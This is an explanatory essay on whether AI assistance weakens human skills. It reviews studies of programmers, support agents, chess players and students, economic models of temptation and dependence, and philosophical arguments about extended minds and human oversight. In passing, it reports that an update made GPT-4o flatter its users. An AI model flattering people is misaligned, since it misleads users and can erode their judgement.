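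Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. People who submit AI-written code often solve a problem on the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall, and make fewer quick retries after a failure because they can't easily debug code they didn't write. Yao combined these three patterns into a score called the AI-prompt signature.

Among users who were not on the rosters, those with a signature one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, when the average gain was 300. The relationship was not significant among users on the rosters. The table groups users by when they entered their first rated contest and shows the change in rating gain per standard deviation of the signature.

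| First rated contest | Not on a roster | On a roster |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | −6 points | −4 points |
| 2019 to June 2021 | −16 points | 0 points |
| After June 2021, when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot launched | −34 points | +20 points |

Only the −16 and −34 are statistically distinguishable from zero. The +20 comes from 260 people and has an uncertainty range of about −30 to +71.

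Yao's explanation is that some people use AI to replace practice while others use it to practise better. Both groups remain on Codeforces, but only the second tends to pass qualifying rounds without AI. If so, supervised contests would only identify the people who have the skill, not teach it. Alternatively, people who expect a supervised contest may practise differently from the start. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and roster users may also have benefited from coaches and teammates.

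The ICPC results fit Yao's account. Among the 67 contestants who started after Copilot's launch, those whose practice had shifted further towards the signature were on teams that solved slightly more problems, about 0.12 more per standard deviation of shift, against an average of 4.8. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.055). Each score also belongs to a team of three, so it is weak evidence about any one member.

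The biggest weakness is that the signature could also come from careful programming, since someone who tests code before submitting would solve more problems on the first attempt. Practice had already begun to change before the AI releases, and the difference between the newest and oldest users was largest on hard problems, even though AI was most likely to help with easy ones. Users whose own practice shifted towards the signature also did not gain less in rating than others. If AI were replacing useful practice, one would expect them to fall behind.

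The contrast between the two groups also depends on who is included. Yao analysed only people who stayed active, and roster users dropped out more often. When Yao relaxed the activity requirement, a stronger signature went with smaller gains among roster users too. Ratings are relative, so they would not show a decline that affected everyone equally. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so some people may have used AI to raise their ratings.

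### Support agents who learned from their assistant

The best evidence in the other direction comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered a large software firm's customers by text chat. The firm introduced an AI assistant in stages. During each chat, the assistant suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore.

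Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

These figures alone don't show that anyone learned anything, since a beginner can copy good suggestions. But when the software failed and agents had to work without it, they still did better than they had before they started using it. The improvement was larger among those who had used it longer and those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

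An outage is much like removing the sidebar in the fraction experiments, except that it happens on the job after months of use. It isn't a randomised test, because managers mostly chose who got the assistant and when, and agents chose how closely to follow it. Agents also improve with practice. Those who never had the assistant went from about 1.8 to 2.5 resolutions per hour over eight to ten months. The main estimates adjust for time in the job, but someone who has used the assistant longer has usually also handled more chats. The outage results are good evidence against a serious loss of skill and somewhat weaker evidence that the assistant taught people.

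Several features of this setting probably helped. The assistant had learned from conversations by the firm's best agents, so a beginner saw examples of skilled work all day. Agents remained responsible for what they sent and adopted only 38% of suggestions on average, so they often had to judge whether a suggestion was good. They also handled similar problems repeatedly, and could see from the customer's next message whether a reply had worked. The colonoscopy system, by contrast, marked suspicious spots for doctors who already knew what adenomas looked like, and did not teach them how to search.

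The agents' starting skill also mattered, because beginners had the most to learn and the best agents were getting back a version of their own methods. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar division in a randomised experiment with customer service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba. Weaker agents gained most from AI assistance, while top performers resolved customers' problems less well with it. The experiment did not test whether anyone gained or lost skill.

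Beginners don't always gain most, though. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers used AI for drafting and later did a task without it. On the unaided task, senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them scored either well or poorly, which suggests that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. A patent draft is long, and a junior lawyer may not learn what is wrong with it until much later, whereas a support agent finds out within minutes.

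### What usage data and surveys leave out

AI companies hold records of millions of conversations, but these don't resolve the disagreement between the studies. Fan calls the problem the stock–formation gap, where "stock" refers to people using skills they already have and "formation" to people still acquiring them. Large usage datasets mostly cover the first group and don't test the abilities of either.

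Suppose a senior lawyer and a trainee each ask an assistant to draft the same contract, then change one clause. The records of the two sessions could be identical. The lawyer has saved an hour on work she already does well, while the trainee may have missed an hour's practice or may have learned from reading a good draft. If most records come from people like the senior lawyer, a report that AI use is productive and collaborative can be accurate without showing how trainees are learning.

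Controlled experiments, by contrast, test ability, mostly among learners, but the largest in Fan's evidence have about 1,000 participants. Fan identifies only two sources that combine scale with a measure of ability: Codeforces and an adaptive-learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT appeared, students on the platform spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores then fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised work. This comparison over time can't establish the cause, but a general decline in students' ability would not explain why the unsupervised scores rose.

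Many claims about long-term decline have even weaker evidence. The claim that experts' intuition is fading rests almost entirely on self-reports such as those in the oncology study. Ehsan and colleagues also cite research linking greater confidence in AI to less critical thinking among knowledge workers. That is only a correlation, and people who dislike checking things may be more willing to trust AI. They also cite radiographers' anxiety about deskilling, but this anxiety doesn't show that radiographers' skills have declined.

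The claim that AI slows the growth of programmers' skill over years rests on correlations. So does a finding, cited by Yao, that doctors in emergency departments learned more slowly after adopting an algorithmic tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That study tested unaided performance but followed the doctors for only three months after AI was introduced.

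### Fewer beginners

AI could also reduce the supply of skilled people without making any user less capable, if firms hire fewer beginners or give them less to do. Suppose a law firm used to hire ten trainees a year to review contracts and now hires four, who do it with AI. If all four become excellent, a study of AI users will show good results. It won't include the six people the firm no longer hires, who may never learn to review contracts. The firm's average skill might even rise, because beginners now make up less of its staff.

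There is some early evidence, cited by Fan, that junior hiring has declined at firms that adopted AI (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025; Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Earlier research cited in the customer-support study found that such firms tend to be larger, younger and more productive than others, and these differences could also affect hiring.

Hiring data also don't show which tasks juniors have stopped doing. Juniors probably lose little training when they stop copying figures between spreadsheets, but they lose more when they stop writing first drafts and finding the mistakes in them. The evidence that firms hire fewer juniors is therefore stronger than the evidence that firms have cut the work that juniors learned from.

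In the customer-support study, fewer agents quit after the firm introduced the assistant, mainly because newer workers stayed. The researchers could not see whether the firm later hired more or fewer beginners. They point out that it might hire more, since beginners had become more productive, or develop AI that replaces them.

The clearest example of beginners losing practice comes from robotic surgery and predates generative AI. In a 2019 study that Yao cites, Beane found that surgeons at the console could control procedures themselves and needed less help from trainees. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, although some trainees found other ways to learn. The trainees kept their jobs, so a count of jobs would not have shown the change.

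## Whether users and competition correct the problem

Some of the surgical trainees who got less practice because of the robot found other ways to learn, and perhaps most people would do the same. Adults can decide how much help to take. A company whose product leaves customers less capable should lose them to a company whose product doesn't. If users and competition both correct the problem in these ways, nobody else needs to intervene.

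Caosun and Aral's model partly supports this view, since a worker who foresees the loss of skill and sets their own level of AI use never falls into the augmentation trap. Real users have to notice the loss and then limit their use. If software decides what they see, they also have to be able to control what it shows them. Those who want to leave need a better product to switch to, which some company has to find worth selling.

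### Noticing the loss

People often can't tell how much they have learned with AI. In the Turkish mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues, students who had practised with the open chatbot did worse on the exam than the control group, but PsyPost reports that they felt they had learned just as much. Students who had used the guided tutor thought they had done better than the control group but had done about the same. Even high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. The open chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, and students copied its mistakes onto their practice sheets.

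*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard assistant with three other designs in a study of 85 people. Those who used the standard assistant learned least but still thought they understood the material well. The design that gave people the most accurate view of their own understanding also took more mental effort.

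People also misjudge what they gain from AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 participants on small tasks such as adding 27 and 56. One group predicted that they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, but another group, given a chatbot, used it for 47%. People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which could easily be chance, and on the easier tasks it made them ten seconds slower. They accurately estimated how long they would take alone, but badly underestimated how long it takes to write a prompt and read the reply.

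A little experience did not correct the mistake. People who had to do two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, while people who had started alone chose it for 27.7%. Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so the gap between predictions and results is a difference in group averages and doesn't show that any one person misjudged their own use. AI also reduced mental effort in the second study, though by less than people expected, and some may have found the reduction worth a few extra seconds.

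Much bigger losses can go uncorrected for longer. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used up to 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary school students in one Chinese county. Within six months of students taking up AI, their homework scores had risen 18% and their monthly exam scores had fallen 20%, compared with those of students who never took it up. Students chose when to start, so something else may have changed at the same time. The fall in exam scores is also surprisingly large, given that the time saved on homework was only 5% to 6% of weekly study time.

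Strömberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why nobody reacted more strongly, although they did not test them:

- Each teacher usually sees one subject, where a fall of this size is large but not extraordinary. It occurs in about 4% of the monthly records of students who don't use AI.
- School administrators see averages. AI lowered the county's average by only 3.4% over the first two school years, because few students were using it yet.
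- Students and parents see the whole fall, but it builds up over six months, so they may not connect it with AI.

Homework scores had also stopped being a useful warning of poor exam results. Among AI users who scored above average on homework, those with higher scores tended to do worse in exams.

There was some correction, however. Students who had used AI for five months were about 25% behind in early 2023 but only 16% behind by June 2025, and the pattern was similar when the researchers followed only the earliest users. Students or teachers may have adapted. The improvement is encouraging but slow, since a student who started secondary school in 2022 was nearly halfway through it by June 2025.

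If people would hold back once they noticed, telling them should help. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Designing Against Deskilling* with 704 British adults, who practised fractions with an assistant and then took a test alone. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave full answers only on request. Between problems, some participants saw a message about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skills.

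The message roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer. Those who saw it solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% for the other AI users. The evidence for both effects is fairly weak, because Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests and the usual two-sided intervals just reach zero. The message did not measurably improve how accurately people judged their own ability, so it may have worked as a reminder rather than by correcting a mistaken belief.

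The same experiment offers some support for letting adults choose. Among participants who had the assistant without any message or reward, only 39% ever asked for a full answer, although one was always available. This group solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for people with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The chess players who knew

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a 12-week trial with people who had good reasons to hold back. In *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, Glessmer (2026) describes the participants as 216 members of chess clubs with at least a year of training, about half of them aged 18 or younger. They received $10 for taking part and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

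Everyone played training games against a chess engine set to their level. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the app told them at critical moments that there was a best move to find, without showing it. After they moved, the app confirmed that they had found the best move or showed and explained the one they had missed. The researchers randomly gave some players one extra feature, a button that revealed the best move on demand.

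| | Automatic tips only | Automatic tips and the button |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement after 12 weeks | 64% | 30% |
| Training games played | | 24% fewer |
| Requests per game, first week | None possible | About 5 |
| Requests per game, last week | None possible | 11 |

Players with the button did better in training at first, but the others eventually caught up. When everyone played without AI, those who had trained with the button did substantially worse. The gap remained in tests weeks after training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

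Strong and weak players both overused the button, so skill did not protect them. More motivated players, measured by the hours a week they had spent on chess before the trial, lost much less learning, but even the most motivated learned less with the button than without it.

Many players knew that the button would not help them improve. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said. Players also reported that pressing it made training less rewarding, which may be why they played fewer games. If improvement were proportional to games played, playing fewer games would reduce the 64% to about 49%, explaining a little under half of the gap.

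Poulidis writes in *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* (INSEAD Knowledge) that the harm came from asking for help in positions that were hard for the player but still within reach. Asking in very easy or hopelessly difficult positions made little difference. This fits Bjork's idea of desirable difficulties, and means a player could in principle have used the button with little harm by saving it for the hopeless positions.

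The trial is strong evidence that knowing about a harm isn't enough to make people avoid it. It is weaker evidence against letting learners control when they get help, because the button also gave away the solution. A button that offered a hint might have done less damage or none. The players with the button improved more than club members who were not in the trial, so they seem to have gained from the app, though much less than they could have. But those members were not a randomly assigned control group.

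When the researchers asked the players with the button what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% chose no tips, the most popular answer. These players may have wanted to remove the temptation, much as most people in the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues set limits on their own apps. But the question was hypothetical, and some players may have disliked the tips.

### How an unused option can do harm

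Economists usually assume that an extra option can't make someone worse off, since they can ignore it. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows how this assumption fails when ignoring the option takes self-control. In its model, a junior researcher chooses between a short project and a long one in each period. The short project yields a payoff of 1 immediately if it succeeds. The long project yields a larger payoff, but only in the next period, and *G* is that payoff after discounting for the wait.

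A skilled researcher always succeeds. An unskilled one succeeds with probability *p*ₙ when working alone and with a higher probability, *p*ₐ, when AI does the work. But only those who work alone can become skilled. Giving up an immediate reward also has a cost:

cost of self-control = *α*(*τ* − *r*)²

Here *τ* is the largest immediate payoff on offer, *r* is the immediate payoff of the option chosen, and *α* measures how hard the person finds it to resist the largest one. AI raises *τ* from *p*ₙ to *p*ₐ, even for a researcher who never uses it.

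Suppose *p*ₙ = 0.4, *p*ₐ = 0.8 and *G* = 2. The table shows each option's value to an unskilled researcher, after subtracting the disutility of self-control but before adding the value of becoming skilled.

| Option | *α* = 0.5, no AI | *α* = 0.5, AI available | *α* = 1.5, no AI | *α* = 1.5, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short project, alone | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Long project, alone | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.56 | −0.16 |
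| Short project, with AI | | 0.80 | | 0.80 |
| Long project, with AI | | 1.28 | | 0.64 |

Without AI, both researchers do the long project alone. AI makes working alone less attractive because the researchers then have more temptation to resist. For the researcher with better self-control (*α* = 0.5), the value of doing the project alone falls from 0.72 to 0.48.

This researcher would earn 1.5 per period once skilled. With *G* fixed at 2, the researcher hands the long project to AI if they value the next period less than about 78% as much as the present one. The research still gets done, but the researcher never becomes skilled. Fudenberg and Levine call this "blowing off".

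The researcher with *α* = 1.5 abandons the long project and has AI do the short one if the next period counts for less than about 76% as much as the present one. The paper calls this "discouragement", because AI has changed what the person works on as well as who does the work. A more patient researcher refuses to use AI but still switches to the short project, because resisting AI has made the long one too unpleasant. This effect, "reversal", depends on the squared term in the cost formula and disappears if the cost is proportional to the temptation.

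AI can also push people to learn. In the model, skilled people face more temptation because they could earn more right away, so someone may prefer to stay unskilled when *G* is large. AI can make staying unskilled unpleasantly tempting too, so that the person acquires the skill after all. They are worse off by their own standards, even though an employer or teacher would be pleased.

Fudenberg and Levine offer no data of their own. The AI in their model does either the whole project or none of it, so the model can't represent a hint, or an alert like those in the chess app. It does explain why a sensible person might pay to have an option removed. If *α* is zero, nobody would pay for that, and AI could not make the researcher worse off.

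### Training a recommender by refusing

People mostly have to steer a feed through what they watch or skip. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models someone who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Once one of those songs starts, they listen for longer, so a platform that maximises engagement plays the singer. The listener can show that they want calm music by refusing the songs, but then they give up the pleasure of hearing them.

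Let *a* be the value of the tempting item to the listener and *b* the value of the better one. A refusal costs *a* now and brings *b* instead of *a* from then on. If people with this taste are too few to change what the platform plays by default, refusing is worthwhile only for those who look ahead more than

*b*/(*b* − *a*) steps

If the tempting item is worth half as much as the better one, listeners have to plan two recommendations ahead to turn it down. If it is worth 80% as much, they have to plan five ahead, and at 95%, twenty. Listeners who plan less far ahead accept the tempting item every time, so the platform has in effect trained them.

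Five songs doesn't seem very far to look ahead. The longest horizons also occur when the two items are almost equally good, so the listener loses little on each one. But what a person wants can change from one session to the next, so they may have to show their preference again each time.

A "not interested" button makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance, because people can show their dislike without refusing everything tempting. Suppose the tempting item is worth 80% as much as the better one and holds attention for twice as long, and the nuisance of a click equals 5% of the better item's value. The button then reduces the horizon from 5 steps to 3.25.

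The model assumes that listeners know what each item is worth to them and that the platform interprets their behaviour correctly. The TikTok users described by Smith and colleagues, who were careful about which videos they finished, were trying to steer their recommendations in this way with no assurance that these assumptions held. Even successful steering only gets people more of what they value, so someone who thinks a smooth explanation has taught them more than a difficult exercise will steer towards the explanation.

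### What companies earn from

Companies sell assistants in several ways, and each rewards something slightly different. The last column of the table is inferred from how the company gets paid and doesn't describe any particular company's goals.

| Source of income | What brings in more profit | Likely effect on help with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly subscriptions | Renewals, and less computing per customer | Little reason to prolong chats, but dependence pays as well as usefulness |
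| Payment per use | More requests and longer outputs | Long lessons pay well, and so does doing all the work |
| Advertising | More visits and more chances to show adverts | Similar to a feed |
| Personal agents that act unprompted | More tasks handed over | Less practice, though often at errands nobody wants to practise |

Pricing can suit one customer and not another. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment* gives the example of a chatbot that charges per call, where long conversations may be good for a student but not for an engineer who wants a quick answer. A therapy chatbot could also keep people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delayed their progress.

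The chess trial shows how much the method of payment could matter. A company that sold the app by subscription might have removed the button because people who had it played 24% fewer games, while one that charged for each revealed move would have seen requests per game more than double in 12 weeks.

Companies' statements about their goals are more limited evidence. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to ChatGPT to do than about how long they spent there, and that it also paid attention to whether they came back. This statement is evidence of what OpenAI measures and gives no reason to think it wants people to lose skills, but a company could profit from such a loss without intending it.

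Caosun and Aral's equations can show how this happens. Suppose a worker at full skill produces 1 unit a year alone, then hands half the job to AI, with *α* = 1.5, *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 1 in their notation.

| | At first | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Output with AI | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| Output if the worker stopped using AI that day | 1 | 0.5 |
| What AI adds | 0.25 | 0.375 |

In the long run, the worker produces less than before AI arrived but has more reason to keep paying for it. This happens whenever *β* is below 1, meaning that AI adds most for people with little skill. When *β* is above 1, losing skill makes the product less valuable to the customer, so the seller has a reason to prevent that loss. A company that sells AI to expert lawyers may therefore have better incentives than one that sells it to beginners.

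A competitor that offered the same output with less damage to skill would gain customers only if they could tell the difference. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students reward smooth conversation and instant answers because fluency feels like understanding. If so, features that earn an AI tutor high ratings may make it a worse tutor, and a school that buys the best-reviewed tutor could be choosing badly. The argument relies on earlier research about how students misjudge their learning, so it gives a reason to distrust ratings but doesn't prove that the top-rated tutors teach less.

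### Customers who want ability

Some customers pay for ability, or for results that depend on it. Schools are the obvious example because they already give unaided exams, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer study modes, which suggests that they see a market there. A school could try two tutors in different classes and keep the one that led to better exam results, but it would have to ignore the practice scores, and students could still use an ordinary chatbot at home. In the Chinese county, students chose their own tools, and about 80% of those who had used AI for more than five months finished their homework faster than students without AI normally could.

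Employers also need some staff who can check AI's work, which Bastani and colleagues give as a reason why learning still matters for long-term productivity. An accountancy firm that signs off false accounts may lose the client and end up in court, so it has a direct interest in training people to find errors. The incentive is weaker if its trainees are likely to leave, because a competitor then benefits from their training.

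The financial incentive to review AI's work weakens as AI improves. Suppose a skilled review of an AI-written report costs $100, and an error that reaches the client costs $10,000. If one report in 20 contains an error, a review that catches every error saves $500 on average, well above its cost. If one in 200 does, the review saves only $50, and a firm that looked only at these costs would stop reviewing. Its staff would then get no more practice at finding errors, although one report in 200 would still contain one.

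## When losing a skill is a harm, and who decides

If a firm's staff stop reviewing AI-written reports, eventually nobody there will be able to find the errors in them. That loss might be serious, or it might matter as little as forgetting how to use a slide rule. A lower score without AI shows that someone can do less alone. Whether that is a harm depends on what the skill was for and whether the person or anyone else is worse off without it.

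### The case for letting skills go

People have often given up skills when a tool did the job better. Gunpowder put archers and swordsmen out of work, and the printing press did the same to scribes (*The AI Deskilling Paradox*, Communications of the ACM). Most adults now do little mental arithmetic and know few poems or phone numbers by heart, and hardly any want to go back.

Research on earlier tools is fairly reassuring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving. It also cites an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though people with healthy minds are probably also more likely to take up technology. Satellite navigation looks worse, since habitual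 users had poorer spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years.

Even a real decline in a skill may not matter much. *Rage against the authority machines*, a paper about AI moral advisers, treats map reading as valuable only for getting somewhere. Someone who loses that skill but becomes good at using digital devices may be better off.

The case for letting a skill lapse is stronger when AI does the task better than people can. In late 2023, specialists with PhDs scored 65% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best AI model scored 39%. Models overtook the specialists within about a year. If software reads a scan more accurately than a doctor, a hospital that insists on the doctor's reading preserves a skill by giving patients less accurate readings.

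Generative AI may still differ from a calculator. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) points out that earlier tools took over separate jobs such as calculation, while AI also explains, weighs alternatives and recommends what to do. People who use a calculator still know why they wanted the answer, but if they have AI make an argument for them, they may never find out what they think. Margondai and colleagues suggest that, because of this difference, the reassuring history of earlier tools may not apply to AI, but they call this a hypothesis with limited support so far.

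### Tools as part of the mind

A more radical defence holds that people don't lose an ability when they move it into a tool. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers begin with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can rotate a shape on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, but need about 1,000 to rotate it in their heads. They therefore rotate shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they fit. If a brain implant did the rotating, most people would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to describe rotating with a button differently.

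Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks it up in his notebook. The notebook plays the same part in Otto's life as memory does in Inga's, so they conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

On this view, testing people without their assistant is a little like testing Otto without his notebook. Clark and Chalmers accept that the abilities people carry everywhere in their bodies are a proper subject of study, so an unassisted test still measures something real, though not everything the person can do.

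But it isn't clear that an assistant qualifies. Otto consults his notebook whenever it is relevant, can get at it easily, automatically accepts what it says, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. (Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is necessary.) An assistant on a phone may meet the first two conditions. But Margondai and colleagues argue that people should not accept its answers automatically, so someone who uses it well consults it much as they would an adviser. This objection weakens as AI becomes more accurate, but most of an assistant's answers will still be new to the user and so won't meet the last condition.

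Some later versions of the theory are less demanding. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes philosophers who think a tool can extend the mind by complementing the brain, even if it doesn't do the same job. Nyholm (2023) separates AI that extends people's minds from AI that merely enables them to behave in artificially intelligent ways. A student who hands in an AI-written essay she can't explain seems to be using AI in the second way.

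If an assistant is part of someone's mind, depending on it is more serious. Clark and Chalmers imagine a second Otto who has mistakenly written "51st Street" in his notebook and therefore believes the museum is there. Anyone who could edit the notebook could change his beliefs. Otto owns his notebook, but a company can change an assistant overnight, as OpenAI did with an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. That would count against taking people's assistants away and against making people dependent on assistants that a company controls.

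Clark remains optimistic. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that building such hybrid systems is part of human nature. But *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that he also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that let people hand over some of their thinking without weakening the rest.

### Checking the system

The most practical reason to keep a skill is that somebody has to notice when the AI is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Research on pilots, cited by Margondai and colleagues, suggests that automation leaves manual skills largely intact but weakens the skills needed for checking, such as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

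As AI improves, checking its answers can start to do harm. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of an AI's errors but also wrongly changes 1% of its correct answers. If the AI gets 500 of 10,000 answers wrong, the review reduces the errors to 195. If the AI gets only 50 wrong, the review increases them to about 110, because the reviewer wrongly changes about 100 correct answers while fixing only 40 wrong ones. With these invented figures, and if all errors are equally serious, the review is worth doing only while the AI is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. For an out-of-practice reviewer who catches only 40% of the errors, the threshold is about 2.4%.

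Someone still has to establish that the AI is this reliable. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* points out that embryologists can't check embryo-assessment software for bias unless they can still assess embryos themselves. But a small group of specialists could test samples on behalf of every fertility clinic. So if AI becomes reliable, the need to check it is a good reason for a profession to keep the skill, but a weak reason to require it of every member.

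Checking a text for accuracy also can't show whether it says what the user wants to say. An assistant could write a letter of condolence that has no factual errors but expresses nothing the sender feels, and only the sender could tell.

### Losing access

Even a tool that works perfectly may be unavailable, for example when embryologists who rely on software move to a clinic that doesn't have it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep the legal right and the technical means to switch an AI system off but have no workable way of operating without it. On this account, what matters is the practical ability to reverse the decision to use the system.

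Clark and Chalmers reply to a similar worry about Otto's notebook by pointing out that brains fail too, through injury, drink or sleep. This is a fair answer for one person. But a colleague can take over when one accountant falls ill, whereas an outage could stop every accountant who uses the same system.

The colonoscopy studies can be used to estimate how many detections a hospital would lose by keeping its doctors in practice without AI. If AI's benefit matched the eight-point average in the earlier trials, a hospital that switched it off one day in ten would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 1,000. Even if this practice prevented a fall in unaided detection as large as the six points recorded in Poland, it would lose more detections than it saved unless the AI was out of action on more than about 12% of days.

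This calculation assumes that skilled and unskilled doctors reach the same detection rate with AI. If skilled doctors still do better than unskilled ones when both use AI, practice is worth more. Doctors could instead practise on recorded videos without harm to patients, though they would not steer the camera.

This argument applies only if AI is sometimes unavailable, and availability depends on prices, contracts and governments as well as on engineering. A translator who can no longer work without a particular assistant is in a weak position if its owner doubles the price, even if the service has never gone down.

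### Skills that support other learning

Liu and colleagues defended their fraction tests on the grounds that fractions lead to algebra. *Ontological deskilling* describes a similar concern in research on medical training, that trainees who delegate work to AI lose opportunities to repeat it, have it corrected and consolidate what they have learned. A trainee who has judged only a few scans alone may struggle later with difficult ones.

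The calculator studies are a reason not to assume that every early step is necessary. Students can apparently leave some arithmetic to a calculator and get better at solving problems, so teachers need evidence about which skills other skills depend on.

This argument also needs a reason to value the later skill. If children need fractions for algebra, and need algebra only to get answers that a reliable AI would give them anyway, then they have no reason to learn algebra, and so no reason to learn fractions for it. The argument still holds if algebra helps people check the AI or is worth understanding for its own sake.

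Skilled people also teach others. A junior surgeon needs someone nearby who can recognise a bad cut, and a profession that lets its senior members' skills lapse may have nobody left to train the next group. Good AI teaching would reduce this problem, and it is encouraging that the customer support agents seem to have learned from their assistant.

### Skills as part of a good life

Some skills may be worth having even if nobody needs them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, uses the term "human enfeeblement" for a future in which people lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilisation and become like passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) thinks Russell's account misses the worst danger, that people could lose the capacity to care about anything.

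Rousse treats caring as a set of skills that people have to practise: being open to what matters, putting a vague concern into words, committing to something without knowing how it will turn out, and making and keeping promises with others. Someone who struggles to write to a friend after an argument may discover what upset them as they write. If an assistant drafts the message at once, they may send a better message but never learn what upset them.

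The example is believable, but Rousse offers no evidence that people who use AI care less. Handing over one task can also leave more room to care about another, as when a man lets an assistant deal with his mother's insurance forms and spends the afternoon with her. Caring also isn't enough to make a life good, since Rousse accepts that drug cartels care about their work.

*Rage against the authority machines* draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor to make the narrower claim that moral skills are valuable in themselves because they help to form a good character. Vallor has warned that soldiers could lose such skills if AI takes soldiers off the battlefield. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) objects that this treats military virtue as a special kind of moral thinking, which he finds psychologically implausible. If Hovd is right, people who no longer make moral decisions in one setting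 may be able to maintain their judgement by using it elsewhere.

People may want to keep a skill because they enjoy using it well, and better AI affects this reason less than any other. Chess engines have beaten the best human players for decades, yet people still study chess because they enjoy playing it well. This argument supports giving people the time and opportunity to practise what they value, but it doesn't require anyone to keep every skill they have.

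The opportunity to practise skills may be hard to protect, since many people developed theirs only because work or school demanded it. The philosopher Avigail Ferdman calls environments that leave too little room for such practice "capacity-hostile", and says they can weaken capacities including the capacity to will. She favours regulation against AI environments that do this. A regulator would need some way to tell them from environments where people have found something they would rather do.

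### An essay due tomorrow

Suppose a student who wants to become a writer asks an assistant to write an essay that is due in the morning. Whether she benefits if the assistant writes it depends partly on the standard used to judge benefit.

By the first standard, the student's life goes better when she gets what she wants. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes descriptions of this as the dominant view among economists and philosophers. It also quotes the philosopher Chris Heathwood, who distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks only genuine attraction counts towards well-being. The student may be genuinely attracted to writing and merely disposed to get the essay out of the way. But she may also be genuinely attracted to going to bed, in which case that desire counts too.

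Considered preferences, the second standard, are what she would want after thinking it over. The third comes from the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which looks at what people are really free to do and be. Capability in this sense is broader than user capability because it includes resources as well as skills. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) gives the example of two people with the same amount of money, one of whom can do less with that money because she needs a wheelchair. As *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) explains, Nussbaum also leaves people free not to use their capabilities. A student who can write, for example, is free not to write an essay.

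The verdicts depend on who the student is:

| Standard | She has hardly written an essay and this course is her main practice | She writes stories every morning and needs this essay to pass chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desires | Write it, unless her wish to become a writer is stronger and this essay matters to it | Write it |
| Considered preferences | Probably help her to write it herself, but ask her | Probably write it, but ask her |
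| Capabilities | Help her to write it herself, so that writing remains a real option | Write it, since she can already write |

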